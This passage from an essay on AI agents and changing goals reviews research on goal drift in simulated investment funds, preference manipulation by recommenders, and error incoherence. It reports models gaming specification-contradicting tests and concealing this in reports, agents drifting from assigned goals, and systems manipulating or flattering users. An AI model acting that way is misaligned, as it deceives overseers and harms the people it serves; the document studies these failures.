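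If the savings client needs money for her daughter's flat within two years, an assistant that recommends waiting ten years for a payment makes a competence error. The payment would be useless to her however much she cares about the future, and the assistant has failed to work out what the deadline implies.

### Tests for a reversal

A better test for time conflict varies how far away both rewards are. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a study of 30 biases in 20 models. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a decision that differed in one respect, gave them to the model separately and scored the difference between its answers from −1 to 1. Random answers score about 0. On hyperbolic discounting, the average score was 0.24 and GPT-4o scored 0.22, but GPT-4o mini scored 0.03 and Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model,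 scored 0.80. Many of these models showed some tendency to reverse their preferences in the same direction as people. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test compares separate conversations rather than following one agent through time.

Two studies from Carleton University followed agents through time using a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two later. At each of about 20 steps, the agent could take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait for a reward of 2 at the end. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung ran the test 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026). The model took the early reward in 24% of runs, and in about half of those it did so at the first opportunity. But many of the prompts described the model as a child or as craving sweets.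 When the researchers removed the instructions about age and craving, it almost always waited. Requiring it to question itself before each decision made it take the early reward more often.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) extended the test to eight mostly small or older models, which took the early reward in about one run in six. Of the agents that gave in early, 43% wrote about desire, compared with 16% of those that gave in near the end. The later group more often wrote about costs and benefits or said they were tired of waiting. The reasons also matched the assigned roles, with agents playing children writing about cravings and agents playing seniors giving more calculated reasons.

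Present bias cannot explain why an agent waits fifteen steps and then gives in. The small reward is available immediately at every step, while the large one keeps getting closer. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it should look better at each later step under any of the usual discount functions. These late failures look more like random variation, or like a model imitating a person who has run out of patience.

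### Goal drift

An agent on a long task can also change what it pursues even when no reward is getting closer. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No shares served both goals. In some runs, the agent then kept receiving news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, though none explicitly told it to switch. In others, its instructions were to pursue profits temporarily as a means to cutting emissions, and to return to that goal once the fund had reached a certain size.

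They measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure or change of goal. If an agent put 80% of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. They separately scored its failure to sell unsuitable shares.

All four models drifted, but the amount depended heavily on their instructions. Under pressure to care about emissions, agents told simply to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the prompt added that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions completely, drift almost disappeared. Switching goals was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after switching, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest runs it kept a few it should have sold. In general, the agents were worse at selling old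 shares than at buying new ones.

Length alone does not seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift went away. When they filled it with examples of the agent answering in gibberish, the agents got worse as the examples accumulated. This suggests that agents copy patterns of behaviour in their own history, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

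Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models, with a measure that depends only on what the agent holds at the time:

$$GD_t = 0.5-0.5\,\frac{S_t-M_t}{T_t}$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the money in shares that suit the goal, *M<sub>t</sub>* is the money in shares that don't, and *T<sub>t</sub>* is the total. A fund with 70% in suitable shares and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. Unlike a cumulative score, this score returns to zero if the agent corrects its mistake.

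Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the full transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and had them continue it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered when the inherited run also included a long first phase with a different goal.

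In a related test, each model built up its own history by pursuing profits for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, but the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, and the results suggested that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the setting.

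### Knowing the goal and not pursuing it

Several of the models that inherited a drifting fund stated the right goal and still failed to pursue it. They put each new quarter's money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already held. Suppose the savings assistant took over from a worse one and sent every new payment to the cheaper fund but left the client's $100,000 in the expensive one. The assistant would look much like Davidson's weak-willed person, who knows what is best and does something else.

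This case doesn't look much like the conflict Ainslie describes. The agent's pull towards the wrong shares did not grow as a reward came nearer, and it came from a transcript that another model had written. Holton's account fits no better, because the agent never made a resolution. Even the emails in the original trading test are not clearly a temptation. An aligned agent might reasonably treat a message from the fund's investors as evidence about what its principal wants. If it changes course for that reason, it has updated its working goal, perhaps wrongly, but it has no conflict over time.

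The comparison with Davidson holds only if the model judged that it should sell the old shares, and it may not have understood that its goal required this. When Menon and colleagues left out the instruction to use the whole budget, including shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. But the other models changed less, and some drifted even with the explicit instruction. A model's statements about its goal are also uncertain evidence of what guides its choices. In the earlier experiments by Arike and colleagues, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal when asked at the end, so they had apparently lost track of the goal altogether.

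Ozer and Nti found a similar gap between words and actions in later models, though over short tasks. They gave models 20 programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. The models had to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but the prompt also said that a task would be accepted only when every test passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the main test, the models' reasoning identified the contradiction in 95% of attempts, but their reports clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

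Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and no model cheated in 280 further attempts. Weakness of will is usually harder to cure, because a weak-willed person already knows what they ought to do. The models seem instead to have wrongly resolved a conflict between two instructions. That makes the cheating look more like a value error, though hiding the contradiction from the user is hard to excuse as a misunderstanding.

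Developers can try to prevent drift without settling what it most resembles. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual methods as planning, which breaks the goal into smaller steps, and verification, which checks the result before the agent declares the task finished. However, the agent may not follow its plan, and a check at the end may come after much wasted work. The paper proposes a second agent that watches the first and learns when to step in through reinforcement learning. Deciding when to step in is difficult because drift builds up from actions that each look reasonable.

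Menon and colleagues' results suggest another precaution: giving a replacement agent the goal and the current state of the fund, but not its predecessor's full transcript. Somebody then has to decide what to leave out. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, identifies the automatic compression of an agent's history as a separate cause of goal drift. A summary that leaves out the previous savings assistant's bad example might also leave out any mention of the daughter's flat.

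## Serving a person whose preferences change

An assistant with stable preferences will still reverse its plans if the person it serves keeps changing her mind. Suppose the savings assistant has no present bias but its client does. In January, she tells it to save 500 dollars every month and to ignore her if she tries to stop it. On the day of the February transfer, she tells it to cancel, although her circumstances are the same and she has learned nothing new. The assistant is trying to do what she wants, but her changing preferences have led her to give it incompatible instructions. If it always obeys the latest one, it will plan a transfer every month and then cancel it, and she will save as little as she did with the assistant that procrastinated.

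Some writers call an agent statically aligned if it keeps pursuing what its principal wanted at some fixed time, such as the end of its training. A dynamically aligned agent changes its goal as the principal's wishes change. Christiano's aligned agent is dynamic, since it aims at whatever fits the description "what the principal wants". This works well for a client who used to like apples and now likes oranges. It helps less in February, because the client's two instructions concern the same transfer and the description doesn't specify which of her selves it refers to.

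Developers usually design assistants to serve the user's present self. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants target the user's currently inferred preferences and so fail to allow for later change. Preferences often change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger alters people's patience, that older people care more about emotionally meaningful relationships, and that people often come to value an option more because they chose it.

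### When the agent can change the person

An agent can also cause a person's preferences to change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard this and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may both order the food and soothe her worries about her health, because that might satisfy her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up truly content with a diet that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

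Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it from state to state and a fixed reward function scores each step. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the world and the person may both change, with probability

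$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

In the cooperative game between a human and a robot described earlier, θ was fixed and the robot only had to learn it, but here the agent's actions help determine which θ the person will have.

In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Converted Bob scores them at 100 and −100. Each applies his scores at all times, so natural Bob wouldn't want to see the theories even if he came to believe them. Over ten steps, the totals are:

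| What the system does | Judged by natural Bob | Judged by converted Bob | Judged by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by both Bobs' standards. Letting Bob judge each step as he is at the time may seem a fair compromise. The system then maximises

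$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1)+\cdots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1})$$

where *H* is the number of steps. It loses 100 on the first step, while Bob still objects, and gains 100 on every step after that. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

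### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose principal's preferences may change. They test the objectives on Bob's case and several others, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that case, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

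| Whose judgement the agent maximises | What it does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each step (real-time reward) | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| The person at the end (final reward) | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, stopping only at the last step |
| The person at the start (initial reward) | Leaves him alone, but would keep him converted if he started that way | Pushes him into poetry |
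| The person as they would have become without the agent (natural shifts) | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| The person at each step, provided the agent doesn't change how they develop (constrained real-time reward) | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person now, looking one step ahead (myopic reward) | Leaves him alone, but would keep him converted if he started that way | Pushes him into poetry |
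| One self whose judgement the designer trusts (privileged reward) | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Every possible self, none of whom may do worse than if the agent did nothing (ParetoUD) | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. The agent will convert Bob even if there is only one step, because Bob judges that step by the preferences he has after being converted. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers. A model can do well by winning the judge over during the answer, which may help explain why models flatter.

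Initial reward seems safer because the agent gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by, but it can keep people stuck with the preferences they had when the system learned them. If Bob were already a believer at that point, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he somehow returned to his natural state. Initial reward can also push people to become someone they will dislike being. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one and keeps him at it, even though he then scores every step at −10.

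Planning only one step ahead rules out slow manipulation but not quick tricks. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets a better immediate response than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives an agent more time to benefit from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, given a long enough horizon, an agent maximising real-time reward will always cause a permanent change in a person if the person's average score afterwards is higher than any average the agent could achieve without the change.

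The two objectives that leave both men alone do so by tightly restricting the agent's influence. Under the constrained version of real-time reward, the agent may not change how the person would have developed, so a therapy chatbot could not help a patient see things differently. ParetoUD is less strict, because it allows influence that every possible self would welcome. Among the policies that meet this test, the agent picks one it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. But if the selves disagree sharply, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

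A better formula may not solve this. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The researchers give Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the numbers can do both. The cases differ in how each new preference came about and whether it deserves trust, and the model represents neither.

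Even if converting Bob is truly bad, having natural Bob score it low enough to outweigh all the later pleasure would not fix the numbers. If natural Bob could lower his score to prevent his conversion, converted Bob could raise his to ensure it, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that a 100 from one Bob means as much as a 100 from the other, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

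The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in them, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the agent already knows every reward function a person could have. In reality, the agent would have to learn these functions from people whose answers vary.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much such answers vary. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past drinking. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered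 so that participants would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

When these participants saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

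Keswani and colleagues also trained a simple model on each person's answers from each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then used neural networks to predict individual participants' answers. For the 153 people whose answers and session models were both relatively unstable, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable in both respects. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers did worse overall, and the gap between the two groups was 5 points. For the unstable group, a network trained on one session usually became less accurate as people answered more questions.

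It is hard to say how much of this reflects a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that it isn't just random noise, because people were less consistent when they found a choice difficult, weighed more factors or took longer to decide. But noise could produce some of the same pattern. Someone whose values never change might still depart from their usual answer 20% of the time on close calls and hardly ever on easy ones. The headline figure also combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, and few people revise their moral views within one survey.

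Even a steady trend is ambiguous. Many participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. If they were working out what mattered most to them, an AI system should follow their later answers, but if they were getting tired, it should follow the earlier ones. A developer can give recent answers more weight or use training that tolerates random errors. However, the first method amplifies the effects of fatigue if people were tired, and the second treats a real change of mind as an error. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

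These were lay people making hypothetical decisions over a couple of weeks, so the study says little about how values change over decades.

### Past desires, future selves and choices that change the chooser

Even when a change of mind is real, it isn't obvious that the latest view should take priority. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it. Most people would say that, now the desire has gone, he has no reason to write poems. Parfit uses the case against the view that a rational person should care equally about all parts of their life. If past desires don't count, it matters when a person has a desire, and it is fair to ask why future desires should count as much as present ones.

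A past commitment seems harder to dismiss than a past desire. Parfit also describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals may fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. When he asks her in middle age, she may well feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from it. The savings client put her assistant in a similar position in January, though her commitment involved 500 dollars and lasted a month.

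Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that people should decide by taking a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose natural and converted Bob get equal weight. With Carroll and colleagues' numbers, each step of conspiracy theories scores 0, the average of −100 and 100, and each step of being left alone scores −45, so the system should convert him. It should leave him alone only if natural Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. Pettigrew's approach makes the question precise, but somebody has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that if Bob chose new weights at every step, his plans could become inconsistent again.

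Maximizing an average can also sacrifice one self to another. The assistant could share things out more evenly by multiplying the selves' scores instead. If two selves get 5 each, the product is 25, but if one gets 9 and the other 1, it is 9. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) suggests this method for an AI assistant that books restaurants for a group of friends, treating each friend after every ten dinners as a separate individual. The result depends on how often the assistant checks, since a client with ten checkpoints in her thirties and one in her seventies would have ten young selves and one old one.

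L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem for any such calculation. Some choices, such as having a first child, change what people care about in ways they can't properly imagine beforehand. If the savings client asks whether she should have another child, she already knows what being a parent is like, but she didn't when she was deciding whether to have her first. An assistant could have told her then that most parents are glad they had children, but those parents were judging with preferences that parenthood had given them. Paul argues that nobody can make such a choice rationally by comparing how much they would value each outcome, and suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew thinks people can still estimate what they would come to value, partly from evidence about others, but Paul was not convinced when she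 reviewed his book in 2022.

### Conflict within a single moment

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *The self-unalignment problem* that people are not aligned with themselves even at a single moment. In Kulveit's simplified picture, a person has several parts that share an understanding of the world but have different goals, and some process turns those goals into action. "What the person wants" could then mean the outcome of that process, what the parts want, or what they would agree on if the process were better.

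An agent that does what a person asks can weaken the person's other preferences. Suppose a user asks an assistant to help them be more productive at work. The assistant could increase their output, at least for a while, by making them care less about friends, family, sport and art. An agent that instead tries to serve the preferences behind a request can override the request itself. Suppose another user asks for a nice place to go on holiday with his partner. The assistant simulates years of his private thoughts, concludes that he would really prefer to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

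Kulveit doubts that asking a person how they would like their own conflicts resolved is enough, because people's views about how to resolve conflicts conflict too. A person could also settle into any of many stable combinations of wishes and views about those wishes. Giving people thousands of years to think it over might help, but an AI that could arrange this without distorting the result would already have to be well aligned.

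A commenter suggested that AI systems should do what people say and avoid damage. Kulveit replied that these goals can conflict, since almost any action carries some risk of damage. That is true, but an assistant that followed instructions literally would at least have booked the nice hotel. Both of Kulveit's assistants go wrong by acting on a theory about the user without telling the user.

### Consenting to treatment that a later self will refuse

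Psychiatry has a long-running version of the same dispute. A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person states, while well, how they want to be treated in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, the person also consents in advance to admission and treatment against their will. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that they can't revoke this consent in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Many people call such a document a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). Swiss law gives the later self more say. It makes ordinary advance directives binding, but *Differential treatment of individuals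 with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that doctors need not follow one if they reasonably doubt that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes.

In a British survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding directives were a good idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 who were in favour, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. They mostly described a clear shift to a state in which they could not decide well, and some said they became a different person. One wrote "It gives back the power to me" about having given staff permission to detain them if necessary.

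Of the 65 opponents whose reasons were analysed, 40% thought their judgement when ill was still valid. One enjoyed being manic and felt it moved their life forward, but expected psychiatrists to insist on treating it. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Many people on both sides had practical worries, such as that they might change their mind while well and forget to update the document. The response rate was below 6%, and the question opened with the statement that some people think such statements are a good idea, so the true level of support may be lower.

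The case for following a self-binding directive depends heavily on whether the person can still make decisions when it takes effect. Most of Gergel and colleagues' respondents assumed that they would have lost this ability. In that case, only the earlier self is competent to decide, and following the directive looks much like following any patient's last competent wishes. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that doctors are usually meant to enforce these contracts while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Waiting until the patient has clearly lost competence may defeat the purpose, since people write these contracts to get treatment early. A self-binding directive also combines planning ahead, which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports as a right, with involuntary treatment, which it rejects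 altogether.

The best evidence on outcomes concerns ordinary directives. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 people in France with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been hospitalised against their will within the past year. People who had experienced mental illness themselves offered half of the participants help with writing a directive. Over the next year, 27% of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. The share admitted for any reason was similar, at 36% and 40%.

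This fits with other research. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which directives and similar plans reduced involuntary admissions by about a quarter. In *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, nine of eleven controlled studies of similar planning found no significant difference in overall hospital admissions. Planning ahead seems to make people more willing to accept admission, or hospitals less likely to force it, without keeping many more people out of hospital.

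Only 107 of the 196 people in Tinland and colleagues' treatment group completed a directive, and only 29 used theirs in a crisis, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the directives and how much from the conversations with peer workers. The results also don't show whether making a directive irrevocable helps.

### What an agent can do

Following the principal's present wishes is the simplest policy, and it is right when she has permanently changed her mind. It also keeps her in charge, which matters if the agent has misunderstood her earlier instructions. But it means the agent will help her act on every passing temptation. If the agent's training also rewards it for satisfying her, it has a reason to change her wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

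An agent can protect her plans by honouring her earlier commitments, but it must decide how firmly to hold her to them. Designers of apps that limit screen time face the same problem. *SwitchTube* (2026) says that the present self, not trusting the future self, delegates a goal to the app, and that the commitment may fail if the future self can override it too easily. If it is too hard to override, the app may hold someone to a goal that no longer suits them.

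A notice period is a promising compromise for the savings client. Suppose she can cancel the transfers at any time, but the cancellation takes effect the following month. If her present bias is as strong as the procrastinating assistant's, she will want to cancel February's transfer on the day it is due. By then she can only cancel March's, which still looks worthwhile to her, so she keeps it. If she loses her job or has lastingly changed her mind about saving, she can stop after one unwanted transfer. The notice period works because present bias disappears when the choice is a month away, while a real change of mind persists. It would do little for someone in a manic episode that lasts for weeks.

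An agent can also ask its principal to reflect. It could show her the January instruction, ask what has changed and let her decide. Her reasons would help it tell whether she has lost her job or is just tempted by a coat, which her choice alone would not reveal. But the agent can steer her answer by choosing when to ask and how to word the question. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people are more likely to prefer a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the facts are the same.

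Agents could instead try to limit their influence. They can't avoid it entirely, since a recommender has to recommend something and whatever it chooses may change its user. A similar problem arises with nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice that steer them towards an option. Nudges are commonly judged by whether people consider themselves better off afterwards, but converted Bob would say that he was. Pettigrew suggests asking whether people would approve of the nudge both before and after it, which is close to a one-step version of ParetoUD.

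Kanwal and Tran want developers to actively govern how AI systems affect people's preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection. That could allow more good influence than Pettigrew's test, but would also give developers more power over what people come to want. Pettigrew's stricter test seems enough for the savings assistant. The assistant could teach its client how fees add up, since she would welcome this both before and after. If it calmed her fears about old age so that she stopped complaining about her balance, she might thank it afterwards, but she would not have agreed to this in January.

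## Failures of means: false beliefs, poor planning and lapses

An assistant can understand its client, pursue her goals consistently and still serve her badly. The savings assistant that kept its client in an expensive fund had the right goal throughout. Such an error can come from a false belief, a failure to find something out, a bad plan or a mistake in carrying out the plan.

### Where a competence error begins

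The assistant might keep its client in the expensive fund because an out-of-date list gave it a false belief, because it failed to seek information and never compared fees, or because it carried out a good plan badly by placing an order with the wrong fund code. It can also plan badly from true beliefs. Suppose it knows about the cheaper fund and knows that a large gain in one year would push its client into a higher tax band, but sells her whole holding at once because it never connects the two facts.

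One of these errors can lead to another. For example, an assistant that never looks up fund fees will probably have false beliefs about them. Identifying the original error still matters. A new list of funds would correct the false beliefs, but an assistant that doesn't check fees will be wrong again when they change.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to separate false beliefs from bad choices in 18 AI systems. Most were fast models that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. The researchers took 19,663 moments from tasks such as moving objects around a simulated house or handling an airline's customers. For each, they asked the systems what the agent should do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether its last action had worked and what it was carrying.

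The most accurate system, GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose a wrong action about 12% of the time. In 85% of those cases, it had answered every factual question correctly. Among the faster systems that chose correctly more than half the time, this share ranged from 49% to 81% and tended to be higher for the more accurate ones. The better systems mostly understood their situation, and their remaining errors came mostly from choosing badly.

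Some of those errors may come from a false belief about something the researchers didn't ask, so Li and colleagues also built situations in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the right action. Models that read every fact correctly, and chose perfectly when given the facts alone, lost 20 to 45 percentage points of accuracy when they had to read the facts and choose at once. A short program that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time. These models were like the assistant that knew about both the fund and the tax band.

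### Slips, lapses and mistakes in people

The standard classification of human error comes from the psychologist James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). A slip is an action that does not go as the person intended, as when a nurse reaches for one vial and picks up the one next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a surgeon forgets to remove a swab before closing a wound. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows a faulty plan, as when a doctor takes a heart attack for indigestion and prescribes an antacid.

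In slips and lapses, a person carries out a good plan badly, while mistakes cover false beliefs, missing information and poor planning. James Reason divides mistakes into two kinds. In a rule-based mistake, a person applies a familiar rule, such as "a burning pain after dinner is indigestion", where it doesn't fit. In a knowledge-based mistake, they have no rule for the situation and reach a wrong answer because they understand it incompletely.

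Slips happen mostly in familiar tasks that need little attention, so practice does not protect people from them. A driver who means to stop at a shop on the way home may drive straight home instead. Such slips usually follow a habit, so they are not purely random.

People tend to notice slips sooner than mistakes, because a slip produces a result they didn't intend, while a mistake goes according to plan. When a doctor misdiagnoses a patient and prescribes an antacid, the patient takes it and nothing looks wrong until the patient gets worse.

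Reason also separates variable errors from constant ones, using the example of two riflemen. One scatters shots around the centre of the target. The other groups every shot tightly but off to one side, probably because the sights are out of line. Statisticians call the first kind of error variance and the second bias.

### Splitting a model's error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this distinction to language models. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing something nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They split a model's error on each question *i* into squared bias and variance, and defined error incoherence as the share that is variance:

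$$\text{error}_i=\text{bias}_i^2+\text{variance}_i \qquad\qquad \text{error incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The split is simplest for a test that a model either passes or fails. If the model fails it with probability *p*, the error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*<sup>2</sup> and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose two savings assistants do the same job many times, and each job has to pass ten checks:

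| Assistant | Checks it fails | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same two every time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Each of the ten, one time in five | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Assistants A and B fail equally often, but a client could learn which two of the ten checks A fails and do those herself. She couldn't do this with B, which might fail any of the ten.

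For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues split error into bias and variance using the probability that a model gives to each answer. Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the typical distance between the model's average answer and its individual answers. Other distance measures gave the same general results.

The study, from the summer of 2025, mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. It used two multiple-choice tests (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. The researchers normally collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same unchanged model. The variance therefore came from randomness in how the model generated answers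 and, on the two multiple-choice tests, from differences in the worked examples shown before each question.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and a toy optimiser

The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that, in every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. On the software problems, the same was true of attempts that took more actions.

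Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and, except in Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct errors, but they could not confirm this.

The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors also became more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not. Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, AI models, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Because the survey had only eleven judges and no objective measure, it is weak evidence about anything except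 how people use the two words.

To study the effect of model size under controlled conditions, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than others, which made the bottom harder to reach. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict the next step from the current position, using 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The researchers then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the bottom it ended up.

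Larger models ended up closer, but they reduced bias much faster than variance, so incoherence rose with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. However, the models always chose the most probable next symbol, so repeating a run from the same point would have given the same path. The variance in this experiment comes from the different starting points, which isn't quite the same as a language model giving different answers to one question.

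### What critics of the study say

In their summary, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. If so, they argue, researchers should worry relatively more about training models on badly chosen goals.

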